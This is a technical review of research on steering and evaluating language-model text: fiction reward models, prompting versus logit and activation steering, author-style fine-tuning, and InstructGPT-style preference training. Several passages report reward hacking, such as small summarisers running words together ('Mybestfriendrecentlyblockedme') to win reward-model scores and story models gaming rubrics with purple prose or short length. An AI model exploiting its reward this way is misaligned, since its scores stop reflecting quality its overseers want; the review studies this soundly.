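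*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used 93,729 pairs of stories, but only about 6,000 of them reflect the choices of actual readers, taken from the popularity of stories on a Chinese website. In about 30,000 pairs, a language model had deliberately damaged a human-written story, such as by changing the ending so that the plot no longer made sense. In another 10,000, one model could see how the human author had continued the story and another could not. In the remaining half, a larger language model either picked the better of two stories or wrote the one that counted as better.

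The researchers had first tried using the human continuation as the better text. The resulting reward model scored below 30% on a test where guessing gives 25%. It had apparently learned to tell human prose from machine prose by surface features, which helps little in choosing between two machine-written stories.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) prioritized expert judgments over a larger number of judgments. Professional screenwriters chose one story from each of more than 4,000 pairs, and the researchers added pairs on which several commercial models agreed. Their reward model writes an analysis of both stories before it picks one.

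All three groups tested their reward models against choices that the models had not seen in training:

| Reward model | Whose choices it should match | Guessing | Best general-purpose model | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit users, between two stories | 50% | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 78% |
| Xia and colleagues | Annotators, among four stories | 25% | 66.3% (GPT-4o) | 75.0% |
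| Li and colleagues | Screenwriters, between two stories | 50% | 62.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 68.3% |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the judges and the number of options differ. Within each row, special training added between 5 and 9 points. The gain in the last row is only just larger than the sampling error of about 6 points on 500 test pairs. The general-purpose models are also old, and current ones may have closed the gap. *UniCreative* (April 2026) reported 80.7% agreement for another reward model that compares stories in pairs, against 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

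These studies conflict on whether a reward model should reason before choosing. Fein and colleagues found that training the model to write out its reasons lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. In Li and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model reached 68.3%, while an ordinary reward model of the same size reached 54.1%, close to chance. The training may explain some of this difference. Fein's model was trained to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, whereas Li's was trained to imitate only explanations that had led to the screenwriters' choice, and was then rewarded for correct choices. That last stage added about 5 points. The ordinary reward model in Li's study was also so inaccurate that almost any alternative would have seemed good by comparison.

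Several general reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the four-story test, and one scored 14.9%. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tend to favour machine-written stories, but a person wrote the best story in 509 of the 1,133 test cases. Training a story-writing model on such a reward would push it away from human writing.

### Do better rewards give better stories?

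A reward model's agreement with human choices matters only if it leads to better stories. Xia and colleagues tested whether it does by using reward models to select stories, without training the storyteller. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, human annotators ranked them, and each reward model picked one per premise. Their model's pick ranked lower than another reward model's pick in less than 30% of head-to-head comparisons.

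Their model favours stories that mix very short and very long sentences, as human authors tend to do, but its preference is too strong. On a standard measure of this mixture, its picks scored 11.8% higher than the correct answers, and the gap was slightly larger when it picked the wrong story. This does limited harm when the model only chooses among 16 finished stories, but a model trained to write stories using this reward could learn to alternate fragments with page-long sentences.

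Li and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories and had people compare its stories with others on 300 new prompts. Readers preferred it to the same model before reward training in 72.4% of cases and preferred the earlier version in 17.5%, with ties in the rest. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 59.1% and 25.4%. Both leads are far outside sampling error for 300 prompts. But the model had also been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text before the reward training, so its win over Gemini doesn't show the effect of the reward alone. A better test of the reward's effect compared two versions that differed only in whether they were trained with the reasoning reward model or the ordinary one. Readers preferred the version with the reasoning reward model in 62.7% of comparisons.

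Other researchers have stopped training reward models for fiction. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score hides which qualities have improved, and that a reward model becomes outdated as the storyteller's writing changes. They have Gemini 3 Flash grade each story during training on a rubric with six merits, such as character depth, and ten faults, such as predictable plots. They also add a human-written story to each group of attempts as an example of what scores well. Training a model with 9 billion parameters this way cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge. In a blinded comparison, readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's.

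A detailed rubric also has loopholes. Models trained on the rubric's merits produced purple prose, so Rajendhran and colleagues added overwrought language to its list of faults. Shorter stories scored too well because they had fewer sentences in which to make mistakes, so the researchers scaled the reward by length. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also trains a storyteller with a Gemini model as judge, and instructs the judge not to prefer a story merely because it is shorter.

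## Why do broader comparisons disagree about the best method?

The 2022 story study tested only four systems. Two later studies tested many more and reached opposite conclusions. Ashok and Póczos found that prompting beat logit manipulation on most tasks, while Lorandi and Belz concluded that specialised systems consistently beat prompted general-purpose models. The conflict is smaller than it sounds because the two studies shared only one specialised system, DExperts, and Lorandi and Belz seem to have run it with its steering switched off.

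### Crowd workers rated prompted texts highest

Ashok and Póczos used models with 7 billion parameters. For each stylistic attribute they took 50 openings (20 for world news) and had every method write one text for each. These are the crowd workers' average ratings out of 10 for the attribute with Mistral Instruct, an instruction-tuned model:

| Attribute | No steering | FUDGE | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt | Human writer |
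|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | not tested | 7.35 | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.92 |
| Positive | not tested | 7.49 | 8.11 | 7.69 | 8.04 |
| About world news | 6.79 | 7.14 | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalist | 7.08 | 7.18 | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 6.76 | 6.97 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Ironic | 6.92 | too slow | 7.65 | 7.18 | 7.91 |

On four attributes, the zero-shot prompt beat FUDGE by 0.5 to 0.8 points. These gaps are only slightly larger than the spreads Ashok and Póczos give for the ratings (±0.38 to ±0.51), so no single attribute's result is conclusive. But prompting also beat FUDGE with two other model families. For positive sentiment, few-shot prompts scored 7.96 with Falcon Instruct and 8.02 with MPT Instruct, while FUDGE scored 7.34 and 7.56 on the base versions of these models.

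Prompting did this with one plain sentence per attribute, which the researchers did not try to improve. They tuned the logit methods only lightly. Ashok chose the settings by reading five sample texts per option on the sentiment task alone, so FUDGE might have done better on the other attributes with more careful tuning. Ashok also wrote all the human texts, so a method rated close to human came close to only one researcher's writing.

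No method made much difference to sensationalism. The openings came from CNN and Daily Mail news stories, and workers already rated the unsteered continuations 7.08.

The published scores also leave out whether a text followed the instructions in the prompt. Workers answered a separate question about this, but the scores cover only the attribute and fluency. For example, when Mistral Instruct was told to continue "A lot of drivers put a" in a positive way, it replied, "Sure, I'd be happy to help." The reply is fluent and positive but doesn't continue the sentence.

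Prompting looked much worse on hard attributes, which were checked by a program. Across five sets of openings, zero-shot prompting produced exactly five words between 0% and 34% of the time, and exactly ten words between 8% and 15% of the time. (Zhan and colleagues found that current models still miss exact word counts about half the time.) Zero-shot prompting was much better at producing a single sentence, with 88% to 100% success.

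NeuroLogic, a form of logit manipulation, was even worse at counting words but always produced two to three sentences, while prompting did so 78% to 98% of the time. NeuroLogic tests each candidate token by having the model generate the most probable continuation and checking the result, so it can detect when a text is about to run too long.

Some of the other figures look wrong. All the methods scored 0% for "exactly 1 noun" and "exactly 2 verbs" on every set of openings, but 94% to 100% for "exactly 0 pronouns". A program that nearly always counted zero words of each type would produce this pattern, so a counting error is more likely than a failure by every method.

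### Classifiers favoured specialised systems, but mainly on topic

Lorandi and Belz started from 380 publications and narrowed them down to systems with available code and models. They added two prompted models and two popular older systems, which made twelve in all. The systems received the same openings, and three classifiers per attribute scored the results. No people judged the texts. These are the average shares of texts with the requested attribute:

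| System | Sentiment (guessing: 50%) | Topic (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup | 91.5% | not tested |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, few-shot | 82.1% | 51.1% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, zero-shot | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% (science only) |
| DExperts | 50.4% | not tested |

The results for sentiment and keywords hardly contradict Ashok and Póczos. On sentiment, the best prompted model matched the best specialised systems. On keywords, C BART, a fine-tuned model that revises a text by inserting and replacing words, included all four required keywords every time, whereas Llama 2 did so in about 28% of its texts. Both studies found that prompting is weak when a program can count what is missing. However, C BART's texts scored lower on fluency, with a SLOR of 9.7 against 13.2 for Llama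 2.

The real disagreement is about topic, where GeDi led Llama 2 by 28 percentage points. The prompt is probably part of the reason. The four topics are the categories of AG News, a collection of world, sports, business, and science and technology stories. All three topic classifiers and GeDi's helper model were trained on this collection. Llama 2 only received an instruction to write a text "with a World topic", which didn't specify that this meant international news. Most systems did worst on world and business, while GeDi and Prior CTG did well on all four topics. Ashok and Póczos used the clearer phrase "World events" in their prompt and had people judge whether the text fit the topic.

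PPLM's 72.1% is not comparable with the other topic scores. PPLM had no match for three of the four topics, so Lorandi and Belz ran it only on science and technology, the topic on which every system scored highest.

The few-shot prompts had a different flaw, which was that their examples of positive and negative sentiment expressed no feeling. The positive example was about the Moon's interior cooling, and the negative one was about the size of a sail that a company was testing. Two such examples lowered Llama 2's score from 90.7% to 82.1%, but this is weak evidence about few-shot prompts with good examples.

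The prompted models, Llama 2 and Falcon, also date from 2023, and newer models would probably do better with the same instructions. A clearer instruction might have helped Llama 2 too.

### Why DExperts scored no better than chance

Lorandi and Belz also compared their scores with those in the original publications, which was possible for eight pairs of scores from six systems. The correlation was only 0.31, and they warn that published results may seriously misrepresent what these systems can do.

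The largest drop was for DExperts, from 95.4% to 50.5%. Lorandi and Belz's appendix lists a steering strength of $\alpha = 0.0$, whereas the original developers used 3.2. The steering strength multiplies the difference between the expert and the anti-expert, so setting it to zero leaves GPT-2 Large without any steering. That model continues the comparison's neutral openings positively about half the time, so one would expect a score of about 50.5% without steering. Unless the appendix contains a misprint, the drop is due to how DExperts was re-run rather than to the method itself.

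This one pair strongly affects the overall comparison. Without it, the correlation is 0.74 and the published scores look like a reasonable guide to which systems work well, although the seven remaining pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

Some scores still differed in the re-run. On sentiment, Prior CTG fell from 99.7% to 91.6% and BOLT from 80.1% to 64.9%, while CAT-PAW, another logit-manipulation system, rose from 49.1% to 76.5% on topic. These changes can't be attributed to the systems' quality alone either, because CAT-PAW wrote only about science and technology in the re-run, and each original study had used a single classifier of its own.

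A second system, Multi CTG, also scored at chance. It should control sentiment and topic together, but it got both right in only 12.5% of its texts, the rate expected from guessing among the eight combinations of two sentiments and four topics. Separately, it scored 50.1% on sentiment and 24.9% on topic, also close to chance. A working system would hardly match guessing so closely on every measure, so a fault in the set-up seems likely here too.

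Re-running other people's systems on shared data is still worthwhile. But when a system scores at chance level, researchers should check its settings, preferably by reproducing one published result before changing anything.

### Correcting a biased classifier

Averaging three classifiers reduces the effect of each one's mistakes but doesn't eliminate it. The order of the top sentiment systems also depends on how the classifiers' results are combined. Using the majority label for each text instead of the average raises GeDi's score from 91.2% to 97.4% and moves it from third place to first, while Prior CTG drops from first to third. The strict classifier that put GeDi well behind Prior CTG on sentiment came from Prior CTG's developers, but on topic their classifier scored the two systems about equally, so it doesn't always favour Prior CTG.

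If one knows how often a classifier is wrong, one can try to correct its scores. Suppose it judges a share $a$ of texts correctly, whatever their sentiment, and a system succeeds in a share $p$ of its texts. The classifier recognises most of the successes and mistakes some failures for successes, so the measured score is

$$m = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

Solving for the true success rate gives

$$p = \frac{m - (1-a)}{2a - 1}$$

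The formula gives 93% with the strict classifier's figures (85.7% accuracy on customer reviews and a score of 81.0% for GeDi), but 103% with those of the most accurate classifier (95.2% and 97.6%). A result above 100% is impossible, so the most accurate classifier must make fewer mistakes on GeDi's texts than on reviews. Perhaps the sentiment in steered texts is more blunt than in customer reviews.

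A sound correction therefore needs the classifier's error rates on the texts under test. To estimate them, the researcher would compare the classifier's labels with human labels on a sample from each system. With 300 labelled texts and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error on that accuracy is about 3 percentage points.

It is also better to estimate the error rate for each sentiment separately. The classifier from Prior CTG's developers missed 27% of positive reviews but mistook only about 1.5% of negative reviews for positive ones. GeDi scored almost perfectly on negative texts and lower on positive ones, and some of that gap may come from the classifier.

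### Prompting against fine-tuning at the same size

Both studies mostly compared large prompted models with small specialised ones, or prompting with logit manipulation. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same instruction-tuned models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each model had to answer an ordinary request and work in one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

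For each concept, the researchers assembled 144 training examples, half of them with the concept, at a total cost of less than a cent. Another language model wrote the steering prompts. An LLM judge then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency, and the researchers combined the three scores $c$, $r$ and $f$ with the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

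A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept gets $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. If the concept is missing, the answer gets 0 however good it is otherwise.

Prompting averaged 0.894. LoReFT, which trains small adjustments to the activations, averaged 0.741, and LoRA, which trains a small set of numbers added to the weights, averaged 0.615. Full supervised fine-tuning scored 0.676, but the researchers had the resources to run it only for 20 concepts on the smaller model. Prompting averaged 0.715 on that model, only about 0.04 more than full fine-tuning, and most of prompting's lead came from the larger model.

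Those trained methods all learned by imitation. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced RePS, which trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. The answer with the concept always counted as better, so no person chose between them.

RePS resembles DPO but leaves the starting model's probabilities for the two answers out of the comparison. The researchers argue that a penalty for moving away from that model would work against the goal, since a model hardly ever mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. A rival method that kept the starting model as a reference scored only about 0.15 with LoRA on the smallest model, compared with 0.80 for RePS. These are the average scores for prompting and training:

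| Model | Prompt | LoRA, imitation | LoRA, RePS | Best trained method of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.49 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.55 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.27 |

Training on pairs beat prompting on the smallest model, but prompting was clearly ahead on the other three. A likely reason is that larger models follow instructions better. Poor training settings may also contribute, since LoRA scored lower on the 9B model than on the 2B model, and the researchers say a more thorough search for settings might improve its score. The Gemma 3 models wrote longer answers and were tested on a different set of concepts, so scores are only safely comparable within a row.

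Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran a similar test in October 2026 with 23 methods and more measures of unwanted side effects. They used the two Gemma 2 models again, so even this recent comparison says nothing directly about current models. The table gives changes from the unsteered 2B model, with each quality scored from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
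|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR (activation steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The trained methods expressed the concept more strongly than either prompt, but the better prompt's answers stayed closer to the request. Someone who cares only about the attribute would choose A-PSR or fine-tuning, while someone who also wants the question answered would probably choose the better prompt. A-PSR also beat prompting on AxBench's combined score. But when the researchers added measures of knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall.

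The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. The fixed instruction added less of the concept to the text than the prompt written by a language model, and it reduced relevance nearly three times as much. Testing only one simple prompt can therefore make prompting look considerably worse than it is.

Steering methods can also score poorly because of a weak set-up. In AxBench, steering with sparse autoencoders scored very low, at 0.165. These networks split a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure in *Steering LLMs?*, the method came close to LoRA's score. That is a large improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in AxBench.

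### Imitating an author's style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested a subtler attribute than any of these studies, a novelist's voice. Language models and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers and the prompted models received the same material: 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content. The prompted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, together covered 50 authors.

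For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. They did this as follows:

1. Buy the author's complete works and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. Have GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage.
3. Train the model to write the original passage when given the description and the author's name.

This is supervised fine-tuning, with no reward or preference data. It suits an author's style because the author's books already provide thousands of examples. The median cost was $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words. One of the writers would earn about $25,000 for a novel of that length, though the $81 excludes the work of turning the model's output into a book.

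The 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own texts, and 516 college-educated general readers joined them. Each judge saw a human excerpt and a machine excerpt without knowing which was which, and had to choose one. The table shows how often they chose the machine's:

| Judges and question | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
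| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which for experts rose from 0.16 to 8.16 on style and from 0.13 to 1.87 on quality. These ratios look more dramatic than the underlying choices because they divide the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's. Judges had to pick one of the two, so the result is the square of the ordinary odds. Choosing the machine 74% of the time, for example, gives $(0.74/0.26)^2 \approx 8.1$. (The percentages for prompted models in the table come from reversing this calculation.) On quality, experts preferred the fine-tuned models only modestly (95% confidence interval roughly 52% to 63%).

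The advantage of fine-tuning is inferred from two separate comparisons with human writers, because judges never compared a prompted excerpt with a fine-tuned one. For the 30 authors with both kinds of model, fine-tuning raised the model's share of wins by a median of 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality, but each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt. The fine-tuned models were also trained on an author's complete works, while the prompted ones were given 20 excerpts, so some of the gain may come from having more material. Among the fine-tuned models, though, the amount of text an author had published made almost no difference.

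Fine-tuning may also have removed stylistic habits that a prompt can't remove. A program for detecting machine-written text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted excerpts that the program scored as most likely to be machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. General-purpose training makes a model good at following a request for Atwood's style, but it may also give the model a recognisable style of its own.

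The two groups of judges looked for different things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper based on the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay judges, analysed the reasons judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a text was to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and specific choices of imagery and syntax. The experts also agreed with each other far more. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, experts judging text from the prompted models scored 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for general readers.

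This matters for the results of Ashok and Póczos, whose crowd workers rated prompted texts about as highly as a human writer's. Crowd workers can probably tell whether a text is positive or about world news. But for irony or excitement, professional writers might have noticed a difference that the crowd workers missed between the prompted and human texts.

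## Can a small model trained on preferences beat a much larger unaligned one?

A small model trained on preferences can beat a much larger unaligned one when judges choose the text that better does what the user wanted. OpenAI showed this with human judges in 2022, and an earlier study of summaries suggested the same. The small model's advantage is in how it responds, since it doesn't gain the larger model's knowledge. Its lead mostly shrinks or disappears when the large model has had similar training.

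### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues had people compare each model's summary of a Reddit post with the one the poster had written. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. Both figures come from comparisons with the posters' summaries, so they allow only a rough estimate of how the two models would compare directly. The small model's odds against the human summaries were 0.61/0.39, or 1.56, and the large model's were 0.75. If a single number can describe each system's quality, dividing the odds gives 2.07, so people would choose the small model's summary over the large model's about 67% of the time.

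OpenAI had fine-tuned the losing model, which it says has 12 billion parameters, on the same kind of summaries, so the model was not unaligned in the sense of being a base model. The result shows that training on preferences can improve summaries more than a tenfold increase in size combined with imitation. It doesn't show that preferences are a better use of the same labour, because the large model learned from whatever Reddit users happened to write, while the small one also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to spend the same effort on high-quality example summaries and train a model on those, but they couldn't afford it.

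Length accounts for part of the lead. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models trained on their choices learned to write close to the maximum of 48 tokens. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = s_A - s_B + c \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

where $P(A)$ is the chance that people choose system A's summary over B's, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the systems' strengths, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the summaries, and $c$ measures the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero predicts the result for summaries of equal length. For the larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, this lowered the win rate from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size. If the same fraction applied to the 18-point gap between the 1.3B model and its larger rival,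 about 12 points would remain.

The same study also includes a real base model, in a test on news articles. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Model | Training | Average length (characters) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | Preferences, Reddit posts | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7B | None after pretraining, prompted with examples | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B | Imitation, Reddit posts | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B | Preferences, Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |
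| 6.7B | Imitation, news articles | 300 | 5.40 |

The small model beat a base model five times its size, but only by 0.26 points, and its summaries were longer. Its ratings rose by 1.28 points per 100 extra characters, so at the base model's average length it would have scored about 4.55, slightly below the base model. The base model's ratings rose much less with length, and lengthening its summaries to 166 characters would have raised its score only to 4.67. The two models were therefore about equally good at this task. A large model trained on news summaries scored clearly higher than the small one, though it also wrote nearly twice as much.

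### Does the summarisation result replicate?

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the training with OpenAI's published comparisons and open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, used in place of human judges, chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 6.9B model also beat its supervised version at every summary length, so longer summaries alone don't explain the gain.

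The smallest model was less dependable. The researchers trained each size four times with different random seeds, and two of the four 1B runs ended with win rates below 20%. Those two models had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme", which the reward model scored highly. Their KL divergence from the starting model had reached about 50 and 85, while OpenAI's successful 1.3B model, trained with the same penalty strength of 0.05, had stopped at about 18.

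Small reward models may be part of the problem. The 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, while the 6.9B one agreed on 77%. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed similar weaknesses in their 1.3B reward model. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, it preferred a summary with a pointless "What should I do?" at the end about two times in three, while their 6.7B model preferred the original three times in four. A developer who wants a small model can still train it with a larger reward model, as OpenAI did for the smallest InstructGPT.

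### InstructGPT against GPT-3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the best-known comparison between a small trained model and a large base model. OpenAI's contractors preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The often-quoted win rates of 85% against plain GPT-3 and 71% against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt are for the version of InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters.

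The few-shot prompt was reasonable, but the search for it was short. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and they used the one that scored highest with the reward model. The test requests came from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. These customers had written their requests for earlier versions of InstructGPT. This favoured the trained models, so OpenAI repeated the test with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

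To check whether InstructGPT was preferred only because it had learned its contractors' tastes, OpenAI recruited judges who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did. Reward models also correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. But none of these judges were the customers who had written the requests, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

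Published win rates for the 175B models allow an estimate of how much supervised fine-tuning achieved without preferences. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time (odds of 5.67) and the supervised version 73.4% of the time (odds of 2.76). Dividing these odds suggests that the supervised version would beat GPT-3 about 67% of the time. In log-odds, supervised fine-tuning accounted for about two fifths of the total gain and training on preferences for the rest. The same method puts the supervised version about level with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt, but contractors ranked the supervised version somewhat higher, so the estimate is rough.

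Not all fine-tuning makes a large model a strong competitor. OpenAI also fine-tuned 175B GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections consisting mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. Such collections are poor preparation for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of customers' requests.

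*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concludes that RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. That is a fair reading of the results for the requests tested, but it doesn't mean the small model could do more than the large one.

### What does the small model gain?

OpenAI also ran the models on standard tests, which they took without examples in the prompt. Higher is better in every row:

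| Test | 1.3B GPT-3 | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Translating French into English | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |

The small model stayed far behind the large one on most of these tests, and preference training lowered its scores on three of the five. Its one big gain, on sentiment, came mostly from interpreting the prompt better. With 15 examples in the prompt, the 1.3B GPT-3 scored 84.2 and the 1.3B InstructGPT 83.8, so GPT-3 could already classify sentiment but needed examples of the task.

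InstructGPT's performance losses would have been larger if OpenAI hadn't mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reward training. Without that text, the small model's translation score fell to 19.9. Even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the lost reading skills, and it lowered the reward considerably.

Human evaluators found the larger InstructGPT models more truthful and informative than GPT-3, but the 1.3B version was slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

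It did become better at responding to some requests for an attribute. OpenAI gave the models openings that could lead to offensive text and measured the average toxicity of the continuations with an automatic classifier, where lower means less toxic:

| Model | No instruction | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175B GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| 1.3B InstructGPT | 0.228 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
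| 175B InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, all three models were equally toxic. A request for respectful text had no effect on the large base model but lowered the small trained model's toxicity score by about a fifth. This is close to the advantage Castricato and colleagues reported for their small storyteller, although the model here responds to a written request instead of learning a single fixed attribute. A request for biased text hardly affected the small model but made the large InstructGPT model much more toxic.

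Some requests are too hard for a small model even after training on preferences. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, using written feedback that identified them. InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the 175B GPT-3. The 175B InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time, no better than the base model.

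### Separating knowledge from behaviour

A small trained model and a large base model differ in both size and fine-tuning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduces emulated fine-tuning, a way to vary the two separately. The method estimates how a model would behave if it had been pretrained at one scale and fine-tuned at another.

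The method uses the same idea as DPO: the change in a model's probabilities during fine-tuning reveals the reward it has learned. A program can measure this change in a small model and apply it to a large one:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P_{\text{large}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{P_{\text{small, tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{small}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

This is the DExperts formula with a strength of 1. The tuned small model acts as the expert and its base version as the anti-expert.

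Suppose a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and treat each possible continuation as a single token. These are invented probabilities:

| Continuation | Small base | Small tuned | Large base | Large base with the small model's tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | 60% | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| "George Eliot" | 20% | 49% | 36% | 88% |
| "Jane Austen" | 20% | 49% | 4% | 10% |

After tuning, the small model answers the question, but its choice between the two authors is still a guess. The large base model assigns the right author a higher probability but usually continues with another question. Multiplying its probabilities by the factors by which tuning changed the small model's gives a model that answers and is usually right. A judge comparing only the tuned small model and the large base model might well prefer the small one, because it at least answers.

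Mitchell and colleagues found that increasing the scale of pretraining mainly improved factual accuracy, while increasing the scale of fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness. The division isn't clean, but it explains how the 1.3B InstructGPT could beat a much larger unaligned model on customers' requests and still lose to it on tests of reading and translation.

### When style passes for knowledge

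Judges can also overestimate a small model because its answers sound competent. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in their training data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

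These models learned by imitation, so the study isn't direct evidence about training on preferences. But it weakens any claim that rests on ratings alone. It also matters for reward models, because one trained on the choices of people who don't check facts gets little signal to score correct answers above plausible but wrong ones.

This is less of a problem for many attributes. A reader can tell whether a story is sad without looking anything up, and if a user only wants a sad story, the style is a large part of what they asked for. But a sad account of a real event also has to be accurate, which ratings for sadness don't measure.

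### Can a few examples replace the training?

If a good prompt could make a base model behave like an assistant, the small model's better results would mostly reflect how poorly the larger model was prompted. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a prompt can produce much of this behavior. Their fixed prompt, URIAL, needs as few as three worked examples. In their tests, base models using it matched or beat some instruction-tuned versions.

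They also compared base and tuned models token by token. They let a tuned model write an answer and checked at each step which token the base model would have ranked first. The two agreed at most positions, and most of the differences were in style, such as connecting phrases and safety warnings. Huang and colleagues applied the same test to their 1B summarisers and also found that most tokens were unchanged. The differences were mostly at the beginning and the end. The base model answered the Reddit poster's question instead of summarising the post, and didn't stop at a suitable length.

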